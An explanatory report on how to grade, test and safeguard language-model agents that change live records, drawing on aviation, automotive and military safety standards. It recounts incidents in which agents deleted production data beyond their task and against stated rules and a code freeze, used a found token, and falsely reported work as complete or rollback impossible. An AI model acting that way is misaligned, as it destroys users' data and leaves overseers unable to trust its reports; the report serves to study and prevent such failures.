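# Acceptance thresholds and verification for language-model agents that change live records

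## What can go wrong when a language-model agent changes live records

An agent is a language model, a program that generates text, that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes text for a person to read, an agent can search files, use login keys and contact outside services, as Live Science explains in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Companies now let agents issue refunds, edit customer accounts, write code and manage databases.

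In tool calling, a developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. When the model's output names a tool and fills in those inputs, an ordinary program reads the output, runs the operation and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then generates its next step, and the process repeats until it produces a final reply. Only the program accesses the database directly, using whatever passwords and keys it can access.

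A hypothetical utility company uses an agent to handle billing complaints. A customer complains that last month's bill is far too high. The agent calls one tool to look up the account and another to fetch the meter readings, which show that somebody typed 8,410 instead of 8,140. It calls a third tool to correct the reading and a fourth to refund the difference. The first two calls change nothing, but the last two are writes, which are any actions that change a stored record or trigger an effect outside the agent, such as an update, a deletion, a payment or an order.

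The billing agent writes to a production system, the live system that an organisation and its customers depend on. Developers normally test changes in a separate copy, the staging environment, where a mistake does no harm. An agent with write access to production can change a customer's account with no person in between. If a production key is left in the staging environment, an agent working there has production access too, even if nobody intended it.

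### Wrong answers and wrong writes

If the billing agent quotes a customer the wrong tariff, the customer may doubt the answer, ask again or ignore it. But if the agent enters a wrong meter reading, the error stays in the record until somebody changes it. Meanwhile, the billing software calculates a bill from the reading and the payment system collects the money. If the payment fails, the customer gets a reminder and later perhaps a debt collector's letter. None of these programs checks the meter again, and correcting the reading afterwards does not recall the letter. As Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, an essay on what happens after agents err, some writes cannot be undone at all, such as sending an email that the wrong person then reads.

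Writes also often go unread, unlike answers, and the only feedback is a return code showing that the database accepted the entry. The agent's own report is not a reliable check either. Vanlightly retells the case of a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. It moved the files one by one to a place that did not exist, which destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, which was empty, as it would have been after a successful move, and reported this stage of the job complete.

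### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an AI agent deleted the company's production data on the afternoon of 24 April 2026. The fullest account is his post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Crane was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, for a routine task in the staging environment. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. When a login detail did not match what a service expected, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, a string of characters that authorizes commands to a service. Crane had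 created the token to add and remove web domains, unaware that it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent used it to send a single command, which in nine seconds deleted the volume, including the live database and the backups Railway kept there.

Railway ran the command immediately, without asking for confirmation. Its dashboard delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent used an older route that lacked the delay, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane says every Railway token is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though the set-up process did not make it obvious which to pick. The token in this case covered the whole account. PocketOS had written rules that forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the rules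 were only text in the model's input, and no software enforced them.

When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it listed the rules it had broken, and the press reported this as a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent broke them, and the session log is a better guide. ServiceNow, which sells controls for agents, notes in *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* that a model can write a fluent explanation after the event that has no causal connection to what happened.

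Accounts of how much PocketOS lost vary by day. On the Saturday, the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Rental companies had no record of customers who were arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Stripe, the payment service, kept billing newer clients who were no longer in PocketOS's database.

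The deleted data was later restored. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes a post by Crane from Sunday 26 April saying that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. (Leib calls that Sunday the day after the incident, which is off by one day according to Crane's own dates.) Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a similar post dated 27 April and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also reports that the customer got back "all their data", and explains that the old route had made the backups look unavailable when they were not. Summaries based on Crane's first post omit the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, still records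 a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but 30 hours was the time between the deletion and Crane's first post. Before the data was restored, the rental companies had to work a Saturday without their bookings.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a service in which an agent builds applications from descriptions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been working with the agent for nine days. He was using it to build a front end, the screens that people see and use, for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report that the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reprints.

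Lemkin then ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing could change until further notice, and by SaaStr's own account gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent already had write access to the live data because Replit then kept it in the same database used for development. The agent responded to some empty query results by running commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin disclosed the loss on X on 18 July 2025.

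The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. SaaStr says that Replit's design offered no way to enforce one, and nobody at SaaStr had realized that the preview and the live application shared their data. Replit has since separated the databases. According to its documentation, the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy.

After the deletion, the agent's output stated that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces. it-daily's *Thousands of data records deleted* is therefore wrong to call the loss irrevocable, as is the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* to call it "permanent data loss". It is less clear how much working time Lemkin lost. heise online's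 *Artificial intelligence* reports that he lost around 100 hours, but SaaStr says he had worked for 100 hours before the deletion, so one figure may be a misreading of the other. The Stack doubted that such a new project should be called "production" and pointed out that Lemkin had not posted the full prompts. If the project was not really in production, less was at stake than the headlines suggested, though the agent would have had the same access to a busier database.

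A year later, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had confused a developer's live environment with the test one and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data.

### Errors that nobody reports

A single wrong entry can go unnoticed for years, unlike a missing database, which people notice within minutes. An agent that makes 1,000 writes a day and gets one in 500 wrong leaves two wrong records a day, or about 730 a year. Each may look ordinary: a refund on the account of another customer with the same surname, a reading with two digits swapped, a payment plan that starts a month late. Automatic format checks miss these errors because the account exists and the reading is a number. Vanlightly warns of such results, which have the right structure but badly wrong content. Restoring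 last night's backup doesn't help either, because it contains the same errors.

Replit's agent also produced this less noticeable kind of wrong data. According to it-daily, Lemkin said the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people and generated false reports.

Published incidents over-represent sudden losses, because a case reaches the press only if somebody notices the error, traces it to an agent and makes it public. A founder whose database has been emptied will quickly do all three, but a utility customer who has paid a little too much probably never finds out. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, but no such collection can include damage that nobody noticed. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) lists some failures other than deletions, including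 an Instagram support chatbot that let hackers hijack thousands of accounts, but these were also big enough to make news. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of writes that went right. Incident reports are good evidence of how badly an agent can fail, but they are close to useless for estimating how often a billing agent will put a refund on the wrong account, which requires testing the agent.

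### Tolerance, testing and recovery

People discussing such incidents tend to confuse three questions: how many wrong writes the organisation can tolerate, whether this agent stays within that limit, and what happens when it makes an error anyway.

The people who answer for the consequences should decide how many errors are tolerable. The limit will differ between a misspelt street name and a wrongful disconnection, so writes are sorted into severity tiers by how bad an error would be. Whether the agent stays within the limit has to be measured. The consequences of an error depend mostly on things outside the model, such as permissions, human review and backups.

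Nearly all of the public argument over PocketOS concerned permissions, confirmations and backups. Crane addressed the agent's reliability by insisting that PocketOS had used the best model on the market. But that doesn't establish how often the model makes wrong deletions, and Crane's account mentions no limit on them and no test of whether the agent stayed within one. Vanlightly argues that since agents will make mistakes, recovery deserves as much thought as prevention. That seems right, but operators still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and test whether the agent stays within that limit. For example, a utility that can reverse any refund within a day still needs to know whether it will have to reverse three a month or three hundred.

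The utility can find out by running an acceptance test, in which the agent must reach a pass mark fixed in advance before it may go into use. Before the first run, the utility writes down how many wrong refunds it will allow in how many test requests, because a team that sees the score first can usually find a reason why it is good enough. It also matters exactly what was tested. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive first responded to the deletion by saying that it should not have been possible and "We have evals for this" (evals are tests of a model's behaviour). Abdelwahab describes a set of such tests for Railway's own assistant. If the chief executive meant those tests, they were run on a different agent from the one that sent the command.

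Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification (the written statement of what it must do), from validation, which checks whether the specification is right. Suppose the billing agent's specification requires it to replace an estimated meter reading with the one a customer sends in. The agent does this in every test run, so it passes verification. But on many meters the last digits, often in red, are decimals, and some customers will include them. The agent then enters a reading many times too large, as specified. Repeating the same test will not expose the fault. Somebody has to find out what customers really send and add a comparison with past consumption to the specification.

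Both kinds of failure occurred at PocketOS in one afternoon. The agent broke a written rule against destructive commands, and testing whether the agent obeyed that rule would have been verification. Railway's old route worked as designed. According to Abdelwahab, the caller proved its identity and named an operation, and the operation ran. That design had suited automated scripts, whose writers knew what they were deleting. It was the wrong specification once agents began sending the commands, and checking the route against its own design would have found no fault.

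## How safety-critical industries grade software, and how far the grades fit agents

Most engineers who build aircraft, cars, chemical plants and medical devices use grades to decide how much checking their software needs. They work out what could happen if a piece of software fails, look up the matching grade in a standard, and then carry out the design, review and testing that the standard lists for that grade. These activities are called the level of rigour. The utility could use such a scheme for its billing agent, but some of the activities only make sense for software whose behaviour someone has written in code.

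### IEC 61508 and its failure rates

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and several industries have adapted it. It applies to safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The more a plant relies on the function to reduce risk, the higher the level.

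Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously. A shut-off valve may sit idle for years, so its limit is a probability of failing when the plant finally needs it. A function that works all the time, such as the speed control on a machine, has a limit per hour. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, lists approximate figures for both:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
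|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

In the standard each level is a band of rates, and these figures are the upper ends of the bands.

IEC 61508 keeps the middle column for functions that have to act no more than once a year. The billing agent makes 1,000 writes a day, or about 42 an hour, so the hourly column applies. There, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, during which the agent would make about 4.2 million writes. Using the middle column by mistake would allow one wrong write in ten, a limit more than 400,000 times looser. It is also easy to pick the wrong column for a program that checks the agent's work. If the agent gets two writes a day wrong, the program has to catch an error twice a day, so it belongs in the hourly column.

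### Aircraft, cars and health care

DO-178C is the guidance that aviation authorities accept for software on board aircraft. Engineers classify the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or none. The software then gets the matching design assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect. Lohn's examples of level A and B software include fly-by-wire controls and autopilots.

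The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet: 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Some objectives concern code coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Lohn pairs the levels with approximate failure rates, from one in a billion hours at A to one in a thousand hours at D, but these are targets for the aircraft's functions, and developing software to level A under DO-178C does not establish a failure rate for it.

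ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles and derives from IEC 61508, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and rates how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
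- Controllability runs from C1 to C3 and rates how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm.

A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of the aviation order. Adding the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Only one of the 36 combinations reaches D, and half get no ASIL. An airbag that inflates for no reason is an ASIL D hazard, and a brake-light failure is ASIL B. A higher ASIL requires stricter design and test methods for software, and the standard sets numerical failure targets for hardware.

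IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three classes. In the 2006 edition as amended in 2015, software is Class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, Class B if it could lead to a lesser injury, and Class A if it could not create an unacceptable risk. Protection outside the software, such as an independent cut-off device, can lower the class. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, so they can't justify a lower class by arguing that failures are rare. All classes need written requirements and system testing. Class B adds a documented architecture and unit tests, and Class C adds a detailed design for each unit. IEC has been working on a second edition, so anyone applying the standard should check which edition is in force.

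The NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems in England, including patient-record systems, so it matters to anyone selling an agent that renews prescriptions. The manufacturer must keep a log of hazards, rate each for the severity and likelihood of harm to patients, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work. The standard does not grade the software itself. A companion standard, DCB0160, places similar duties on the organisation that uses the system. DCB0129 is closer to the billing agent's situation than the aviation or automotive rules are, because many of the hazards it covers are wrong records, such as a missing allergy or a dose entered for the wrong patient.

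### MIL-STD-882E: severity and control

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), fits agents better than the other schemes in two respects. It counts financial losses as well as injuries, and it grades software by how much control the software has.

Severity has four categories, numbered from most to least severe, whereas the billing agent's tiers are numbered from least to most severe. A catastrophic mishap (category 1) could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical losses start at $1 million and marginal losses at $100,000, and smaller losses are negligible. Injuries and environmental damage have their own thresholds.

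The control categories run from 1 to 5. Category 1 software acts by itself, and nothing else is designed to detect a mistake and intervene before it does harm. Category 2 software also acts by itself, but an independent mechanism has time to intervene. In category 3, something or someone else has to complete the command, and there are redundant protections. Category 4 software only supplies information for an operator's decisions, and category 5 software has no bearing on safety.

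Severity and control determine a criticality index, which sets how much analysis and testing the software needs. At index 1, the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of this work.

If the billing agent sends one refund to the wrong account, the loss is negligible, so the index is 4. Disconnecting the wrong household could cut the power to a home ventilator and kill someone. If the agent can order disconnections by itself and nothing can stop a wrong one, the index is 1. If a member of staff must complete each order and there are redundant checks, the index is 2. If the agent only supplies information to staff, who make the decision, the index is 3. Even at 3, the agent needs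 more analysis than one that issues refunds unsupervised.

The category also depends on what counts as one mishap. If a fault misdirects 20,000 refunds of $50 and they count as one mishap, the loss is $1 million, which is critical, and an agent that can do this unchecked is back at index 1.

The current version is the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which amends the 2012 text. Slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a working group that will recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a non-government one, or replace parts of it.

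| Standard | Field | What sets the grade | Grades, strictest first | What a stricter grade adds for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety systems in general | Risk reduction expected of the function | SIL 4 to 1 | Stricter development and test techniques |
| DO-178C | Aircraft | Worst effect on the aircraft | A to E | More objectives, fuller code coverage |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Severity, exposure, controllability | ASIL D to A | Stricter design and test methods |
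| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Worst injury, given outside protection | C to A | More design documents, unit testing |
| MIL-STD-882E | US military systems | Severity and degree of control | Index 1 to 5 | Analysis of architecture, design and code |
| DCB0129 | Health IT in England | Severity and likelihood of each hazard | No software grade | Not applicable; the manufacturer reduces each risk |

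### Failure rates for hardware, rigour for software

Engineers call failures from wear random and failures from design mistakes systematic. A relay manufacturer can estimate the rate of random failures by testing a thousand relays, counting how many stick within a year, and expecting about the same rate from the next thousand. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. A fault is there from the day somebody writes it, and in a conventional program the same input in the same conditions normally triggers it every time. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, safety engineers turned their attention from random to systematic failures as software took over more safety functions. India has adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

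A SIL therefore means different things for different parts of the same system. Engineers can calculate whether the valve and the relay meet the required failure rate. For the software, they use the techniques that IEC 61508 lists for that SIL, expecting careful work to leave fewer faults, but there is no accepted formula for calculating a failure rate from those techniques.

Lohn quotes MIL-STD-882E, which says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data. Lohn also quotes DO-178C, which says engineers can't put a number on the chance of an error in a program the way they can for random hardware faults. The DO-178C sentence is about whether an error exists, not how often the software fails in use. A program can contain an error for decades without anyone entering the input that triggers it.

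In the memoir *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, Hegna (2019), a retired safety engineer, calls MIL-STD-882E's approach to software a fundamental error. Hegna would test a random sample of the paths a program can follow, tolerate no failures, and calculate a failure rate from the result at a stated level of confidence. Without this rate, a project has failure rates for its hardware hazards and index numbers for its software hazards, so nobody can tell which are worse. Hegna describes the memoir as advocacy by an experienced non-scholar, but the complaint about mismatched units is a good one.

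It applies more strongly to agents. The billing agent handles the same few types of request thousands of times, so the utility has plenty of past requests to sample and can measure the share of refunds that go wrong. The agent's outputs can also vary for the same input, which makes its errors look more like random failures than conventional software's errors do.

But the count only holds for the kind of requests in the sample. Lohn warns that developers usually test a model on data drawn from the same pool as its training data, and that performance falls as real inputs move away from that pool. Demonstrating a very low rate also takes a very large number of test runs. The utility can measure a rate for the agent, which an aircraft manufacturer would not try to do, but these limits may prevent the utility from showing a rate as low as the grade implies.

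### What carries over to an agent

Grading by consequence carries over easily to agents, because the grade depends on what happens to the customer, not on how the software works. A wrongful disconnection harms the customer just as much whether a language model, a conventional program or a clerk ordered it.

Grading by control also applies to agents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses the automotive scales to grade a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not said how critical the system was, so they estimated this themselves. They rated severity as high because the argument was about severe harm. Exposure could be high if staff across Google used the model on widely used products,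 and controllability was uncertain because the model might get around oversight. They concluded that the system was probably highly critical and needed correspondingly strong evidence. They did not need to inspect the model's internal workings to reach this judgement.

MIL-STD-882E also ranks ways to reduce risk, and the ranking suits agents well. Removing the hazard by design comes first, then design changes that make it rarer or less severe, then physical or technical barriers, then warnings, and last signs, procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, projects should avoid relying on the last group alone. PocketOS's written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands belonged in that group. A token without permission to delete volumes would have removed the hazard by design.

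Tracing requirements to code works poorly for language-model agents. In a conventional billing program, a reviewer can find and check the lines that enforce the requirement that no refund may exceed what the customer has paid, but a language model has no such lines. TR 5469 distinguishes the program that runs a model from the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Reviewers can inspect the program by established methods, much as they would a software library. But the agent's choice of which account to refund depends mostly on the parameters, which nobody wrote as instructions. The utility can still link each requirement to the tests that check it, which is half of what tracing provides.

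Code coverage is even less useful. The program that runs a language model performs much the same calculations whatever the customer asks, so a single request about a tariff may cover most of the code without showing the utility how the agent handles refunds.

A project with an agent at index 1 of MIL-STD-882E would therefore be unable to complete a required task, because nobody can analyse a model's learned behaviour as code. The standard requires the project to record unfinished tasks as a contribution to the system's risk, and someone with the necessary authority has to accept that risk before people are exposed to it. The utility could sensibly copy this rule, since it gives the decision to a named manager and keeps the missing evidence from being overlooked in a test report.

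The tools an agent calls are conventional software. Developers can trace the code that issues refunds, for example, to its requirements and measure how much of it the tests cover, as they would for any other program. A sensible grading scheme will therefore grade the tools separately from the model.

### Giving the agent itself a grade

One option is to grade agents as engineers grade autopilots. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) survey agents in power systems, vehicles, computing and communications, and argue for a shared framework modelled on the graded certification of aviation and cars. They found the same gaps in all four fields, including a lack of standard tests and weak human oversight. Common grades would let buyers compare agents and stop developers from testing an agent that handles prescriptions as lightly as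 one that books meeting rooms.

It is hard to decide what each grade should require. In DO-178C, levels A, B and C differ partly in how thoroughly tests must cover the code, but code coverage means little for a model. People would have to agree on other tasks for each grade and show that those tasks make agents safer.

Car manufacturers have begun to apply safety standards to AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is for use alongside ISO 26262. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), engineers break down the vehicle's safety requirements, assign some to the AI system, and go back and forth between the vehicle's requirements and the AI system's as problems emerge. The paper's example is software that estimates a battery's remaining charge, a single number that engineers can compare with the true value. Complete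 requirements are much harder to write for an agent that accepts any request a customer can type.

Lohn considered grading AI as an operator instead of as software. Pilots and nuclear operators pass exams, build up hours under supervision and remain subject to fitness-for-duty checks, none of which involves inspecting code. Lohn thought this approach promising but not available soon, because the rules assume a human. Human operators also differ from one another, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas every copy of a model shares its faults. However, one thorough test covers all the copies. Since 2020, agents have taken over clerical work that companies used to give to people, which makes the comparison with an operator more natural. A probation period for the billing agent would be easy to arrange, but an agent's good record is a weaker guide than a clerk's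 to how it will handle the next unusual case.

### Putting the grade on a safeguard

Another option is to grade a safeguard instead of the model. A safeguard is anything outside the model that blocks, limits, detects or reverses a wrong write. TR 5469 makes this approach the easiest. It classifies AI in a safety system in two ways.

The usage level describes the AI's role. At levels A1 and A2 the AI works inside the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible at A1 but not at A2. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D it is also outside but has no effect, because engineers have separated the two well enough.

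The technology class describes how well existing methods work. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and Class III had no known methods that would reduce the risk enough when the report appeared. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, so language models probably belong there too. At levels A to C, a Class III model has no recognised route to approval. At level D, engineers can use the risk-reduction methods in existing standards for any class, because safety doesn't depend on the model.

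*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies this to ships taking on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, an AI system estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate shutdown system, run by a conventional controller, closes the valves when the hydrogen concentration is high enough to burn. The controller does this regardless of the AI's forecast, so Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D. They tested the forecasts on data from a laboratory channel because no open data existed for the relevant space in a ship.

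Their classification is open to question. The forecasts are meant to let operators avoid an emergency shutdown, and one of TR 5469's examples of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The AI and the controller can also share sensors. A faulty sensor could then give both wrong readings at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The billing agent raises the same question. Suppose the utility writes a small program that blocks any refund larger than the customer's payments over the past year. Developers can trace, cover and grade that program like any other. But the more refunds the agent gets wrong, the more often the program has to block one, so by analogy with the report's example the agent belongs at level C. The agent's error rate still matters to the utility, even with the program in place.

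The program also catches only the errors its author could describe in a rule. For example, if an agent refunds the right amount to the wrong customer because the two share a surname, the refund is under the limit and the program allows it. These safeguards work best where the dangerous write is easy to recognise, such as deleting a whole volume or disconnecting a household on the medical register.

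TR 5469 sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is a planned technical specification that will set them, under the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The requirements entered ISO/IEC's work programme as Part 1 on 6 May 2024. The project's scope explicitly includes using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October 2026, so a company deploying an agent now has the report for guidance but no finished requirements to follow.

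### Measuring reliability instead

The utility could also judge the agent by measuring its behavior instead of grading it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a profile of twelve metrics that would suit this purpose, although they draw on safety-critical standards and intend the metrics to complement existing evaluations. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measurements such as the rate of unsafe actions, whether the agent waits for confirmation, and whether someone can interrupt it. It offers them as evidence for a conventional safety analysis and does not claim to be a safety standard.

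These measurements are appealing because they cover what the utility worries about. An agent with perfect design documents could still put refunds on the wrong accounts. Measurement also suits a buyer who has no say in how the developer trained the model.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise an objection from safety engineering to the safety arguments of AI developers. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly mainly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests before release are only one part of the evidence. A test can miss a rare failure that a good design would have made impossible.

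This objection is partly right for the billing agent. The utility can't revisit the decisions that went into the model, so it has to rely on measurement more than an aircraft manufacturer would. But it decides which tools the agent gets, what each tool will accept and who approves what, which are the sort of early decisions Feakins and colleagues have in mind. The utility shouldn't give the agent a tool it doesn't need, even if the agent scores well on tests.

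The best arrangement probably depends on the type of write. Refunds are frequent and easy to correct and sample, so a measured error rate can provide most of the evidence that an agent is reliable enough to issue them. Fatal disconnections should be so rare that no practical test could demonstrate the rate. For disconnections, the utility needs a conventional safeguard that its engineers can inspect line by line, or it should leave the task to its staff.

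## Sorting the agent's writes by consequence and setting an error limit for each

Before testing anything, the utility lists what the billing agent can change, scores each kind of write by its consequences and assigns it a severity tier. Then it decides how many harmful writes a year it will tolerate in each tier. A harmful write is a wrong one that nobody catches and reverses before it does damage.

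### Listing every write the credentials permit

The list should include writes that nobody intends the agent to make, such as the deletion that PocketOS's token permitted. An engineer therefore has to build the list from the permissions on each key and database login, because the agent's instructions describe only what it is supposed to do.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose listing the kinds of action an agent may and may not take, then comparing both lists with the credentials it holds. This would reveal a conflict if, for example, the policy allows only reading but the credentials permit writing. Their draft sorts actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating further agents. They also warn that several agents can do together what none could do alone. For example, one fetches the data, another prepares a payment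 and a third submits it.

Suppose the billing agent's database login can also edit the tariff table, because a pricing tool once used the same login. Nobody plans to let the agent set tariffs, but one wrong entry there would change every customer's bill. It is best to remove the permission, and any write that the login still allows needs a tier.

Some tools need more than one entry on the list. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, grades each call together with its inputs, so a bulk delete with a filter and one without can belong in different tiers. The billing agent's single tool for editing customer records can correct a phone number or take a household off the medical register.

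### Scoring the consequences

Severity means the worst credible result of one wrong write for one customer, including what other people and programs do with the record afterwards. The Essential Services Commission, the energy regulator in Victoria, Australia, gives an example in its *Victorian Energy Market Report* (2024). The energy retailer AGL had received a relief grant of A$636.64 for a customer, enough to clear the customer's debt. AGL allegedly disconnected the customer anyway, and paid A$73,968 in penalties. A missing credit can lead to a disconnection when somebody uses the balance to decide whom to cut off.

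*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for scoring risky actions by agents, distinguishes technical reversibility (whether someone can restore the data) from practical reversibility (whether someone can undo the consequences). The utility can reconnect a household within hours, but the household has still spent a night without heating. A refund credited to the wrong utility account is easier to recover than one paid to a stranger's bank card.

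The utility also estimates how long an error would go unnoticed. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems and found that 19 had set off no alert and were discovered through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Bajaj chose and labelled the cases, so the share is only a rough guide. Slow detection matters most when the damage grows in the meantime, as when a wrong address misdirects another bill every month. It matters less for a misfiled note, which usually does little further harm.

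The number of records one call can change is a separate score, because a mild error becomes serious when it affects 10,000 customers. The last score shows who bears the harm. It doesn't change the tier, but the utility uses it later to choose how to set the limit.

A workable rule is to assign each write a tier from 1 to 4 by severity, then raise it a tier if the damage is hard to undo, grows unnoticed or can reach many records in one call. Averaging scores for these factors would be a mistake, because quick detection would then lower the tier of a write that could cause a death.

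| Write | Severity alone | What moves it up | Who bears most of the harm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case note | 1 | Nothing | Utility staff | 1 |
| Contact-detail change | 1 | Misdirected mail builds up unnoticed | The customer | 2 |
| Refund | 2 | Money paid to a stranger may be gone for good | The utility and the customer | 3 |
| Account deletion | 3 | Staff may be unable to rebuild the history | The customer | 4 |
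| Disconnection | 4 | Already in the top tier | The household | 4 |

Contact details are Tier 2 for most customers but would be Tier 4 for households on the medical register. Victorian distributors must give written notice at least four business days before a planned power cut. The Essential Services Commission reports that Jemena, a distributor, failed to notify 49 customers of one in April 2023, including a registered user of life-support equipment. A wrong address could leave such a household just as unprepared. The utility blocks the agent from editing the records of households on the register and leaves them to its staff.

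### Two published schemes for language models

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) grades uses of language models in engineering by autonomy and impact. Autonomy has four levels, from assisting a person to acting without oversight, and impact has three. A matrix converts each combination into one of four risk levels. For example, a tool that suggests better wording for requirements is low risk because an engineer approves every change. A system that decides whether a law applies, for users who can't check the answer, is high risk.

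The billing agent's tiers don't take its autonomy into account. Having a clerk approve every disconnection makes a wrong one less likely, by an amount that depends on the clerk, but no less harmful. Hsu and colleagues would use the approval log to judge how autonomous the agent is. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, they classify the agent as one that works without approval of each action, whatever its settings require. It is safer to set the tier by consequence first and account for review later, using the measured share of errors that reviewers catch. Otherwise the utility could lower a tier just by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

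Bajaj's scheme sets a budget of failures per 1,000 requests: 1 for decision-critical uses such as credit decisions, 5 for customer-facing ones, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as a half. Bajaj also argues, sensibly, that legal, compliance, product and technical staff should choose the class of use together before anyone chooses a model.

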